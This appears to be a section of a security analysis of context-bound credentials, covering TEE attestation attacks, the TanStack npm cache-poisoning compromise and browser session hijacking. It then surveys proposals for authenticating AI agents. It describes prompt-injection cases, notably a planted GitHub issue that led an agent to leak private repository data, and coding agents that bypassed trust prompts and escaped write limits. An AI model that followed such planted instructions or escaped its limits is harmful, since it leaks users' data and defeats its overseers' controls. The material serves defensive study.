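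The proofs of ownership differ in how quickly an owner can withdraw them. With TEE Anchor, the company can revoke one immediately, and checking the revocation list adds less than a millisecond. Intel's design has no way to revoke a single endorsement. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods, but the default in Intel's tool is five years. If a company sells a server after two years, the endorsement could still name the company as the owner for three more. A factory reset prevents this by giving the machine a new identifier that matches no earlier endorsement. The company can also revoke the certificate used to sign a batch of endorsements, but it then has to reissue the ones it still needs.

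### An attack without physical access

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) showed that an attacker can use software alone to extract an even more valuable secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. This secret is the root seed, from which the chip derives its signing keys for all firmware versions.

AMD designed these keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger evidence about new firmware. In simplified form, the chip computes each version's seed by hashing the seed of the next version up:

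```
seed 23 = hash(seed 24)
seed 22 = hash(seed 23)
seed 21 = hash(seed 22)
```

An attacker who reinstalls firmware version 21 and breaks into it can get seed 21, but would have to reverse the hash to get seed 22. The issuer requires firmware version 22 or later, so that attacker is kept out. Someone with the root seed, at the top of the chain, can compute every seed below it and sign a report claiming any version.

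The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. An administrator can replace the firmware without opening the case, so guarding the building does not prevent the attack. AMD also cannot call it a physical attack, since SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a malicious host.

AMD replied in April that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on an earlier one that exploits a vulnerability AMD had disclosed in 2021. This reply is unconvincing, because the versioned keys exist to protect up-to-date evidence from attackers who go back to vulnerable firmware.

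A chip check would reject forgeries made with a seed from the attacker's own Milan server, but it would not catch a dishonest administrator at the cloud company who extracted the seed from one of its registered machines. Until AMD offers a fix, a relying party with valuable secrets could refuse evidence from Milan processors, the only generation on which Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack.

Intel recommends defending against interposers with a cryptographic integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. Intel says this mode can help against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM, but does not say the same of attacks that only read traffic. Preventing those would require new encryption hardware that produces a different ciphertext at each write. Sakurai thinks waiting for such hardware is unrealistic, partly because Intel's earlier version was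 slow. Other researchers are working on chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon. Probing the chip would tend to destroy those variations. The essay on open networks describes this work as a four-year programme.

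## Attackers who use the credential where it is valid

Attackers who relay or forge evidence deceive the relying party about where a request comes from. An attacker already operating where the credential is valid doesn't need to, because context binding can prove which key, machine or workflow sent a request, but not who or what caused it to do so.

### The TanStack compromise

The TanStack project publishes open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. It uses npm's trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived token that GitHub issues to the project's release workflow. On 11 May 2026 an attacker used this method to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, without stealing a maintainer's npm token or altering the release workflow. TanStack's *Postmortem*, which Tanner Linsley wrote the same day, reconstructs the attack.

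The attack began with a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can submit from their own copy of the repository (a fork). TanStack's main checks did not run on it because GitHub was waiting for a maintainer to approve the first-time contributor. But another workflow, which measured how changes affected package size, used the `pull_request_target` trigger. This trigger skips the approval and runs the workflow in the context of the main repository, where it built the outsider's code.

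The workflow's author had seen the danger and meant to give the job only read permissions. Those permissions do not cover the build cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded packages so that later runs start faster. Jobs write to the cache with a separate internal token, and this job shared its cache with the main branch.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May, 17:16 | The attacker forks the repository and renames the copy, which hides it from searches for forks |
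| 11 May, 10:49 | The attacker opens a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build" |
| 11:11 | The attacker adds malicious code, and the size-measuring workflow runs it |
| 11:29 | The job saves a 1.1 GB cache containing the attacker's files, under the name that the release workflow will look up |
| 11:31 | The attacker restores the original code, so that the pull request appears empty, and closes it |
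| 19:15 | A maintainer merges an unrelated fix, and the release workflow starts and restores the cache |
| 19:20 | Code from the cache obtains a publishing token and uploads one malicious version of each package |
| 19:26 | A second release run, which another merge started, uploads a second version of each |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the malicious packages |
| 21:30 | By now TanStack has found the route and deleted its caches |

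The release workflow's publishing step never ran, because the attacker's code had broken the tests that come before it. Instead, the malicious code sent the packages to npm.

Installing one of these versions ran a program that stole credentials. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of TanStack's security advisory, lists cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens, and private SSH keys, which give access to remote machines. The program then infected other packages that the victim maintained. According to SLSA, it spread to more than 170 packages. One victim was the monitoring company Grafana Labs. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports a breach of the company's GitHub environment but no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

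None of the techniques was new. Two years earlier, Khan had poisoned the cache of Google's Angular project with Google's permission, as described in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024). *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* attributes five of its cases to `pull_request_target` and a similar trigger, making these triggers tied for the most common root cause.

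### Why the token's binding did not help

Everything the publishing token stated about its origin was true:

| Fact about the upload | True in the attack? |
|---|---|
| GitHub signed the token | Yes |
| The job belonged to the repository TanStack/router | Yes |
| The job followed the approved release workflow | Yes |
| The job ran on the main branch | Yes |
| The maintainers' code made the upload | No, and no claim covers this |

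Stricter conditions of the same type would not have changed the result. The job ran on the main branch, so a branch restriction would have allowed the upload. A rule that accepted uploads only from the machine that received the token would also have allowed it, because the malicious code was running on that machine.

Proof of possession would not have stopped the uploads either. According to the postmortem, the malicious code read the token from the memory of GitHub's job-running program. Code with that access could also have read an ordinary private key. If the key had been in a security chip, the code could probably have requested signatures from the chip, as the legitimate publishing step would have had to. Remote attestation of the machine at start-up would have produced the expected measurements, because the job restored the poisoned cache after start-up.

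### Valid provenance and the case for isolation

The malicious packages came with valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. Each record correctly named GitHub's build service, TanStack's repository and the release workflow. Several news reports said these records met Build Level 3, the highest level in SLSA's build security scheme. SLSA disputes this, because npm's provenance reaches only Level 2.

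SLSA's *Build* requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the provenance at Level 2. At Level 3, the service must also prevent runs from influencing one another, even within one project, and keep the signing secrets away from the build steps that users write. SLSA argues that this isolation would have stopped the TanStack attack, because an outsider's run could not have put files into the release run's cache.

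SLSA is right about the route through the cache, but almost by definition, because its Level 3 rules explicitly forbid cache poisoning. Maintainers may have struggled to tell whether their builds had the isolation that Level 3 requires. GitHub's guide to Level 3 tells projects to sign through a shared, reusable workflow and states that such builds "inherently meet SLSA Level 3 requirements". Its reasons are that every job gets a new machine and that signing happens away from the build machine. The guide does not discuss caches, but a new machine that restores an old cache is not isolated from whoever wrote that cache. Khan had argued in 2024 that a GitHub release build that uses the shared cache cannot qualify for Level 3.

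GitHub has since closed the path that the TanStack attacker used. On 26 June, it announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) that runs which outsiders can trigger may read the main branch's cache but no longer write to it. Runs started by an ordinary push of new code can still write to the cache, so a malicious dependency in such a run could still poison it for a later release. Self-hosted copies of GitHub may also lack the restriction, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*.

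Level 3 also protects the secret that signs the provenance, which may not be the credential that uploads the package. If malicious code reached a Level 3 build by some other route and found an upload credential there, it could still publish a package. It could not forge the package's provenance, but that would protect only users whose software requires provenance.

SLSA acknowledges that isolation does not make the source code or the build instructions trustworthy, and the unsafe trigger that let the attacker in is outside its scope. Once hostile code runs inside a trusted workflow, no rule about provenance can make the build safe, because the provenance is accurate. A rule that accepted only the expected build service and workflow would have accepted the malicious packages. Even GitHub's route to Level 3 moves trust from individual developers to whoever controls the shared signing workflow.

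Independent rebuilding does not depend on the original build service. Someone else builds the same source on separate machines and compares the results. If the build is reproducible, a poisoned package will differ from the clean one. Rebuilding takes time, so it does not protect users who install a release in its first minutes.

### Acting through a logged-in browser

Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* describes a feature that guards against the use of a stolen cookie on a different device. It doesn't stop an attacker who runs malicious code on the victim's own computer, because that attacker can use the victim's browser without copying the cookie or the key stored in the computer's chip.

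Gomez demonstrated this for the security company SpecterOps in *Return of the Cookie Monster* (2026). Chrome and Edge contain a testing interface for developers, the Chrome DevTools Protocol, through which another program can list the open tabs, take screenshots, load pages and run scripts in them. Since version 136, Chrome cannot be started with this interface open on the user's normal profile, so an attacker who restarts it with the interface open gets a browser with no logged-in accounts. Gomez's tool instead opens the interface inside a browser that is already running.

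The attacker can then load a page in a background tab and read its contents. The browser attaches the user's cookies, and the chip signs whenever a session needs renewing. The website receives a request from the user's own browser and computer, and the key never leaves the chip. Gomez compares this to the way a user's own AI agent would use the browser.

The technique exploits no flaw in Chrome or Edge. The attacker must already be able to run code on the Windows machine and interfere with the browser's process, according to The Hacker News' *Chrome DevTools Technique Enables Authenticated Session Hijacking in Live Windows Browsers* (2026). The technique therefore does not make a computer easier to break into, but it shows how much an intruder can still do on one where every session is bound. The tool depends on internal browser details that an update can change.

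### The confused deputy

An attacker may not need to run code in the valid environment if a legitimate program there will misuse its own rights for them. Such a program is called a confused deputy, a term from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which also introduced the example of a compiler that overwrote billing records with debugging output.

It happened at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. The compiler collected statistics about its use, so Tymshare's engineers had given it the right to write files in its home directory. The billing file was in the same directory.

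Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler could not reject every file in its home directory, because some users might have legitimate access to files there. A list of forbidden names would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's rights, with no way to state which one it was using. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Capabilities remove the ambiguity because the compiler uses the user's capability to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics.

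Binding the licence to that compiler on that machine would not have saved the billing records, because the compiler was the program that overwrote them.

### Prompt injection and the GitHub MCP case

AI agents are easy to confuse in this way because they receive both their user's instructions and the material they work on as text. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. If the agent follows them, it misuses access it legitimately holds.

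Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with the software that connects AI applications to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. They posted one complaining that the project's author was not widely recognised. In the text quoted in Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they asked the reader to fix this by reading the introductory files of all the author's repositories and writing a chapter about the author.

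The user then asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the public repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories, and put it in a pull request on the public one. The pull request disclosed the name of a private project, the user's salary, and their plan to move to South America.

Nobody stole the agent's GitHub token. Even if the token had been tied to a key in the user's laptop and every request had needed a fresh signature, the requests would have passed, because the agent sent them from that laptop for its user's account. Invariant Labs describes the problem as architectural, not a bug in GitHub's software. Willison calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out.

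Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for agents, as Hardy did for compilers, but they help agents less. Hardy's compiler had fixed code, which could always use one capability for statistics and another for debugging output. An agent chooses which of its capabilities to use while it runs, and injected text can influence the choice. If it holds the right to read a private repository and the right to write to a public one, it can still copy from one to the other. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, connects the formal definition of confused deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can affect things that should be protected from it. When an agent reads strangers' text and then acts, that text can usually affect such things.

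Attackers can also use prompt injection against build systems. daily.dev's *GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning is eating open source* lists AI agents in build workflows as one of the two main ways attackers reach the cache, alongside `pull_request_target`.

### Limiting what an insider can do

Because the relying party cannot tell that these requests come from an attacker, the remaining defences either limit what a request can do or rely on another party to judge it.

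A project can keep signing and publishing away from the code most exposed to attack. CopilotKit's *TanStack Supply Chain Attack and How to Lock Down GitHub Actions* recommends one job that builds the package without publishing rights and another that only downloads the result and publishes it. At TanStack, this would have left the malicious code without a token, as long as the publishing job did not restore the cache. The tests had also failed, so the publishing job need not have started. But a separate signer or publisher signs or publishes whatever the build gives it. If the attacker's code had passed the tests and quietly altered the packages, the publishing job would have published them. Khan demonstrated this for signing with a small program whose source code prints "Hello, World!". The released program prints something else, and its signed provenance is valid.

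Narrow rights work well when the task is narrow. Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. In its own demonstration, this rule would have prevented the agent from accessing the private repositories, but the agent could still have damaged the public one on the attacker's instructions. Some tasks need broad rights. A user who wants an agent to compare two repositories has to relax the rule, and a workflow that releases 42 packages needs permission to publish all 42.

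Short token lifetimes did little against the TanStack attacker. The first release run began at 19:15:44, and npm received the first packages less than five minutes later, at 19:20:39. The attacker held no publishing token during the nearly eight hours between poisoning the cache and the first release, but the poisoned files were already in place when GitHub issued a new token.

Requiring approval for each action could have stopped the uploads. With npm's staged publishing, all 84 versions would have waited for a maintainer to confirm them with a second login factor. nuqs' *Staged publishing for supply-chain security*, by the maintainer of another JavaScript library, points out that an unexpected request also alerts the maintainer to an attack. The maintainer gets no such warning if the attacker's change is inside an expected release, and the hypothetical release that Khan describes had also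 required approvals. People also tire of approving requests. Claude Desktop asks before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs found that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. If the user approves in the same browser that an attacker controls, the attacker may be able to approve too, so the confirmation should come from a separate device.

Automatic filters can replace some of these approvals, but only for things a program can recognise. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning agents' tool calls on public repositories for credentials (GitHub, 2025). This would catch an access token being sent out, but it is not designed to catch personal details such as a salary or a plan to move abroad.

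Monitoring comes last because it usually works after the harm has begun. Both TanStack runs that published packages ended in failure, and SLSA suggests that an alert for failed runs that publish packages would have exposed the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from outsiders. For browsers, Gomez proposes watching for other programs that read the browser's memory and start code inside it. Monitoring can only catch events that are logged, and according to trackr.live, GitHub's audit log never recorded the write that poisoned TanStack's cache.

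A malicious release can also remain available after it is detected. TanStack could not remove most of the malicious versions itself, because npm does not let maintainers remove a version that other packages depend on, so it had to wait for npm's security team. One response is to delay updates so that monitors have more time to find attacks. Since July 2026, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has waited until a new release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. This protects users from attacks discovered within three days.

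TanStack mostly removed the conditions for the attack. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack dropped the dangerous trigger, turned off its build caches and pinned every outside component of its workflows to an exact version.

### Making the attacker stay

Supporters of binding can reply that these cases show it working, because the attackers had to operate inside an environment whose owner can detect and remove them.

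After the owner cleans a compromised computer, the intruder usually soon loses the browser sessions bound to it, but could keep using copied unbound cookies for weeks. At TanStack, deleting the caches and repairing the workflow removed the attacker's way to publish. If the attacker had taken a long-lived npm token, they could have kept publishing from anywhere until someone revoked it.

But the owner has to act before the damage is done. The TanStack attacker needed under six minutes to upload everything, an outsider noticed after about half an hour, and the caches weren't gone until after two hours. Eviction limits an attack that takes days, such as reading a company's mail, much better than one that needs a single upload.

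An attacker who stays inside the credential's valid environment can also be harder for the relying party to notice. Most of the IP addresses used in the Drift theft belonged to Tor, which is easy to spot, whereas the malicious TanStack packages came from the same build service as every legitimate release. Binding therefore shifts detection to the owner of the environment. A large company may watch its laptops closely, but a build machine lasts only a few minutes, and most of the evidence disappears with it.

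An intruder can also collect unbound credentials while inside the environment. The malware in the TanStack packages stole SSH keys and cloud tokens, many of which would have worked elsewhere. Binding one credential therefore helps less when copyable ones are stored beside it.

The reply is weakest for prompt injection. An attacker who writes a malicious GitHub issue never enters the user's computer, so the user has nobody to evict. Deleting the issue removes its instructions, but anyone with a GitHub account can post another.

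## Context-bound credentials for AI agents

An AI agent often works with its user's credentials, such as the SSH key, GitHub token and cloud login already on the laptop. It reads text written by strangers, which may contain instructions meant for it (prompt injection). It starts other programs, hands parts of its task to other agents, and works too fast for a person to check every step. Binding an agent's credential to a key stops a thief from using a copy elsewhere, but the credential must also limit what the agent can do after reading hostile text.

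### How agent tools store credentials

Many agents reach outside services through MCP servers, programs that translate an agent's requests into calls to a service such as a database or code host. Some of these services don't support OAuth. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many MCP tools therefore rely on a long-term API key that the user supplies, often through an insecure configuration file.

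The most widely quoted figures come from a survey by the security company Astrix, which Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, describes:

| What the server's documentation mentions | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| Any credential | 88% |
| A static API key or access token | 53% |
| OAuth | 8.5% |
| A credential of unclear type | 26.4% |

About 86% of the servers whose credential type was clear used static credentials. Of the servers that took API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, settings that a program normally passes to every program it starts.

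These numbers are rough because Astrix used a language model to read the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories, so the percentages reflect documentation, not code. About 30% of the repositories were not real MCP servers, which means the percentages probably describe about 3,600 servers. Astrix also sells products that address the problem.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked. Google API keys made up 19.2% of the working ones and database logins 14%. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, also analysed data from 6,943 machines that the Shai-Hulud worm had compromised. Those machines contained 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, or about nine copies of each on average. Most of the machines (59%) were build machines, not personal computers.

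### The Agent Authenticator

Passkeys protect people's logins from fake sites, but an agent can't use one unattended, because a person has to approve each signature with a gesture such as a fingerprint. In November, Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposed an equivalent for agents. The design divides the work among three parts:

- The agent is the program driven by the language model, together with everything it starts. The design treats all of it as untrusted.
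- The runtime launches the agent and controls its network connections.
- The authenticator runs with separate privileges, keeps the private keys in secure hardware, and signs requests.

When the model requests an action, the runtime reads the address that the signature covers from the live TLS connection, so the model cannot choose it. If a planted instruction sends the agent to an imitation of its company's code host, the agent cannot log in there, because the authenticator has a separate key for each service and none for the imitation.

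A key becomes usable only after a person has signed a mandate, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time. The person signs with an ordinary passkey. The mandate's hash replaces the random challenge that a website would normally send, so existing passkey devices need no changes.

When the agent wants to act, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a record containing the service's address and challenge, the mandate's hash, the action and a counter that goes up each time. If the action needs approval, the authenticator first sends a summary to the person's phone. The approval covers the hash of that one record, so nobody can reuse it for another action. The service repeats the checks and then issues a short-lived token, which DPoP ties to the agent's key. If the counter does not rise, the service treats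 the key as cloned and revokes it.

The service also learns how well the key is protected. The authenticator converts each manufacturer's evidence into one of four assurance levels, which a verifier checks:

| Level | Where the key is |
|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software |
| AL1 | In a system key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity |
| AL2 | In a security chip such as a TPM, while the agent's own software is not isolated |
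| AL3 | In a TEE that also isolates the agent's code and measures the runtime |

A service can then set simple rules, such as requiring AL2 for publishing. AL3 is only as reliable as the processor's attestation keys, and Ganesan leaves physical attacks such as TEE.fail out of scope.

### One task on a laptop and in the cloud

Suppose Alice asks an agent on her laptop to fix a bug, and her company's code host supports the design. She signs this mandate:

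```
key              3f8a...
service          code.example
repository       shop/checkout
actions          read, push a branch, open a pull request, merge
ask first        merge
minimum level    AL2
delegation       allowed
expires          18:00
```

1. At 10:00 the code host sends a nonce. The authenticator creates the key `3f8a...` in the laptop's TPM and returns evidence that includes the nonce. Alice reads the mandate in plain language on her phone and signs it.
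2. The agent writes a fix and pushes a branch. The mandate allows this, so the authenticator signs without asking Alice.
3. At noon Alice moves the session to a confidential VM in the cloud. The laptop's key stays in its TPM. The VM attests its software, and only if the measurement matches does the agent there get the use of a new key, `c04e...`. A child mandate gives it the same rights until 16:00.
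4. The cloud agent asks a helper agent to find out why some tests fail. The helper gets its own attested key and a mandate to read the repository until 13:00.
5. A line that an attacker has planted in a test log tells the helper to push a change. The authenticator refuses, because the helper's mandate does not include pushing. The code host would refuse for the same reason.
6. At 15:00 the cloud agent asks to merge the fix. Alice's phone shows her the request, and she approves it.

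A cloud machine with only a workload identity would rank as AL1. The code host would reject it, because a child mandate may not lower the minimum level.

In the example, the laptop's key still works until 18:00 unless Alice revokes it, so two agents can push to the repository for four hours. Ganesan also does not specify who signs a child mandate. One goal of the design is for a named person to approve every credential, but this would require Alice to be available whenever an agent needs a helper. If the authenticator could sign instead, an injected agent could freely create helpers within its own limits. The TPM would also have to sign each request, adding a delay that Chrome's developers avoided by signing only every few minutes. Ganesan has not built the system and reports no timings.

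### The five incidents

Ganesan compares the design with five incidents from 2025 and 2026 and gives an expected outcome for each:

| Incident | What happened | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP | A planted issue made an agent copy private data into a public pull request | Contained |
| Comment and Control | A pull request's title hijacked coding agents in build systems, which leaked the repository's secrets | Blocked |
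| Coding-agent exploits | Branch names stole tokens, settings files bypassed trust prompts, and agents escaped limits on where they could write | Contained |
| Nx | Malicious packages took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines and used the victims' own AI tools to search for secrets | Blocked |
| Shai-Hulud | A worm stole npm and GitHub tokens and published itself in its victims' packages | Blocked |

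Ganesan calls these outcomes qualitative judgements, based on the incident reports and the design, and describes the security analysis as informal.

In the GitHub case, containment depends on the mandate naming only the public repository, so it has the same limits as Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session. An injected agent can still push a branch with a back door or open misleading pull requests in that repository, and the protection is lost if the task also needs a private repository. Requiring approval for public posts gives the user a chance to notice a leak, but they would have to read the whole pull request to find a salary in the middle of it.

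An agent can also leak what it has read without using a credential. It can put the data in an ordinary web request to the attacker's server, which doesn't go through the authenticator because it needs no signature. The runtime could block requests to unknown addresses, but Ganesan's goals cover only where an agent can authenticate.

The design removes the tokens that were stolen through branch names in the coding-agent exploits. It also prevents files in a repository from switching off the rules, because the authenticator enforces them outside the agent. However, it does not keep the agent in its sandbox. An agent that escapes can still read source code on the disk, alter a script that the developer will run later, or hide malicious code in a branch that it has permission to push.

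The check on who may request signatures has a gap that affects several of the incidents. The authenticator signs only for processes it launched, directly or through other programs. Ganesan relies on this to refuse malicious code on the same machine, such as a package's install script. But if the agent installs the package, the script is a descendant of the agent's process, so it passes the check and can request anything in the mandate that doesn't need approval. An attacker with administrator rights can also defeat the check.

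The "blocked" outcomes for Nx and Shai-Hulud also hold only if the developer keeps no copyable credentials of their own on the machine, such as an SSH key in a file.

### Agents as workloads

Another approach treats an agent like any other program and needs no new protocol. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools. It combines existing standards into the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Each agent gets short-lived credentials and one identifier, which can be a SPIFFE identity. The agent uses OAuth to obtain access on a user's behalf.

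AIMS forbids giving the language model access to any credential, so that injected text cannot make the model reveal one. It also rejects static API keys. However, it makes hardware protection for keys optional and permits SPIFFE's token form, which is a bearer token.

AIMS also does not accept a click on "approve" in the agent's own window as authorization. The service that issues tokens has to confirm the request with the user, for example through a notification on their phone. Kasselman and colleagues admit that the existing protocol for such notifications is poorly suited to confirmations in the middle of an agent's task. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this kind of consent can keep up with autonomous agents at all.

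The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft as a group document, but it is not yet a standard. Basic points were still open at a June meeting, where Carleton asked for specific examples of delegation and Sheffer was unsure whether the workload standards could cover calls to tools without OAuth (IETF, 2026). On the group's mailing list, Bu (2026) argued for separating the part of an agent that plans from the part that uses credentials. An injection that confuses the planner would then still be limited by the other part's narrower policy.

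*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, August 2026) adapts AIMS for platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform never reassigns an agent's identifier, which avoids the recycled names that caused trouble with GitHub's build tokens. Carleton works at Anthropic, but this is an individual draft without IETF endorsement.

### Tokens for one action or one connection

A hijacked agent keeps all the authority of its role. To prevent this, Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, proposes tokens that last for seconds and cover one declared action. This too is an individual draft without IETF endorsement. Suppose a customer-support agent declares:

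```
tool      refund
params    order = "1182", amount = "40.00"
target    shop-payments
```

The issuer puts a hash of this declaration in the token and ties the token to the agent's key. When the call arrives, a checkpoint in front of the payment service hashes the actual tool, parameters and target, and refuses the call if the result differs. If planted text makes the agent change the amount to 4000.00 after receiving the token, the refund fails. The issuer and the checkpoint must write the declaration in the same form before hashing it. Coetzee warns that any difference could let an unauthorised call through, and therefore requires both to use the same code.

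If the agent reads the planted text before it makes the declaration, it will declare a refund of 4000.00, and the hash will match. Only a separate policy, or a limit in the broader token from which the agent derives its single-use tokens, can stop that refund. Coetzee accepts that the system does not stop an agent from taking a harmful action that it has permission to take.

Okutomi (2026), in *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization*, ties a grant to one connection instead. This is another individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed. It addresses "context diversion", in which a service accepts genuine credentials for the wrong customer, task or target. Suppose an accounting platform serves two companies, and an agent presents a valid grant for company A. The platform checks the grant, but then opens company B's ledger because it takes the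 company's name from the agent's request, which names company B.

Okutomi's rules require the platform to determine for itself which company, agent, task and operation it expects, and to compare the grant with those values. The agent also signs a value derived from the current TLS connection, so a copied proof fails on any other connection. Like Token Binding, this connection check does not work when a proxy terminates the TLS connection, and Okutomi leaves that case to a separate set of rules.

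### Delegation between distributed agents

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) applies capabilities to agents that different companies run. In its example, a traveller signs a token that gives a coordinating agent, Atlas, a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris. Atlas gives a flight agent a narrower token to reserve tickets for up to $1,500, and gives a hotel agent a similar one. Once the traveller approves the plan, Atlas revokes the tokens for reserving and issues new ones for paying. The airline follows the chain of tokens back to the traveller and checks that no agent passed on more authority than it had.

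The private keys stay in a wallet, a separate program outside the language model's context. Agents present the tokens as bearer tokens, though a service may also have an agent sign a random challenge.

Attenuating the token at each step does not limit total spending. Atlas could give Skyway $1,500, the hotel agent $3,000 and a car-hire agent $1,000. Each token is narrower than the traveller's, but together they allow $5,500. If Atlas were compromised by prompt injection, it could give ten agents $4,900 each. Someone who sees every payment, such as the traveller's bank, has to keep a running total.

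Revoking a token is also difficult, because a service that checks tokens offline cannot detect that the traveller has revoked one. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest using tokens that expire after about five minutes, or checking every link in the delegation chain online, which takes longer as the chain grows.

Giving each agent its own key does not always show which agent acted. Okutomi points out that an agent that sets up another may keep access to the new agent's key. The service then needs evidence that the creator cannot access that key. For this evidence, the Agent Authenticator requires attestation of every key in the chain.

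The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What a thief needs besides the token | What an injected agent can still do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Authenticator | Use of a key in the agent's hardware | Anything the mandate allows without approval | Paper, not built |
| AIMS | The agent's key, unless it is a bearer token | Misuse any access it has | IETF working-group draft |
| Coetzee | The agent's key and a call that matches the declaration | Declare a harmful action within its limits | Individual draft |
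| Okutomi | The agent's key, used on the same connection | Misuse the task that the service accepted | Individual draft |
| Subramanian and Sengupta | The agent's key, if the service asks | Spend or delegate within its budget | Research proposal |

### Authorizing a request and executing it

All these proposals check a request before it runs. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) distinguishes what such a check establishes from what happens afterwards.

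In their model, an agent sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a gateway that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The proof shows that this agent made this request, in this context, and that the request satisfies a particular version of the policy. It covers hashes of both the request and the context, so it fails if someone presents it with a different request or context. That binds the authorization to its context. It cannot bind the execution, because the proof is finished before anything runs:

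```
valid proof for q_auth    does not imply    q_exec = q_auth
```

Here `q_auth` is the request that the gateway authorized and `q_exec` is the one that the system carried out.

Suppose an agent gets permission to delete a test database, in a context that says the database contains no customer data. If a different program carries out the deletion, that program might delete the live database instead, even though the proof is valid. Or it might delete the right database five minutes later, after a colleague has copied customer records into it. The proof is still valid then, and the request is the same, but the context has changed.

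Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández name remote attestation, TEEs and verifiable execution receipts as evidence that could connect authorization to execution, but do not specify a design. A useful receipt would contain the hash of the authorized request, the command that actually ran, the context at that moment and the result. It would need a signature from a key that the agent cannot use, and attestation could show which program controls that key. For a deletion, the database is a better signer than the agent's runtime because it carries out the deletion and can record what was removed.

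A receipt reveals a mismatch only after the deletion. To prevent a mismatch, the database would have to compare the command with the authorization and check again for customer data, in the same step as the deletion, so that nothing can change between the checks and the deletion.

If nothing can alter a call after it passes Coetzee's checkpoint, the checkpoint does part of this, because it hashes the actual call. Its signed receipts record whether the checkpoint permitted a call, not what the call did. The Agent Authenticator also keeps a signed log that links each entry to the previous one by a hash, but it writes each entry when it signs or refuses a request. Okutomi requires the verifier's result to state that acceptance does not prove the action was correct or successful.

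Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype that binds a proof to the agent and to a hash of its whole plan. The prototype does not implement context binding or execution binding. Generating a proof took about 352 milliseconds and checking it took 309, including the time to start the software. Using one proof for a whole plan takes much less computing time than using one for every tool call, but it leaves more time for the context to change before the last step runs.

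### Products and standards in 2026

Some parts of these designs are sold commercially. Ganesan lists products from Microsoft, DigiCert and Cisco. Microsoft's registers agents in a company's directory with a responsible person, DigiCert's gives agents certificates, and Cisco's Duo authorizes each tool call at a gateway. Ganesan knows of no product that ties an agent's key to both attested hardware and a mandate signed with a passkey. Otsuka and colleagues note that HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores companies' secrets, now accepts SPIFFE identities.

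Company login services and MCP have also adopted ID-JAG, an OAuth extension that lets an employer decide which applications an agent may reach. But according to Ganesan, ID-JAG depends on the user's login session and carries no evidence about the agent's key or machine. The Agent Authenticator would connect to MCP through DPoP, but MCP's maintainers have not finished specifying how MCP will use DPoP.

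The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April. NIST asked how organisations identify and authorize agents and which controls could prevent or limit prompt injection. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the US government's new abbreviation for AI), now has a summary of the comments, and NIST says it will add further material on a rolling basis.

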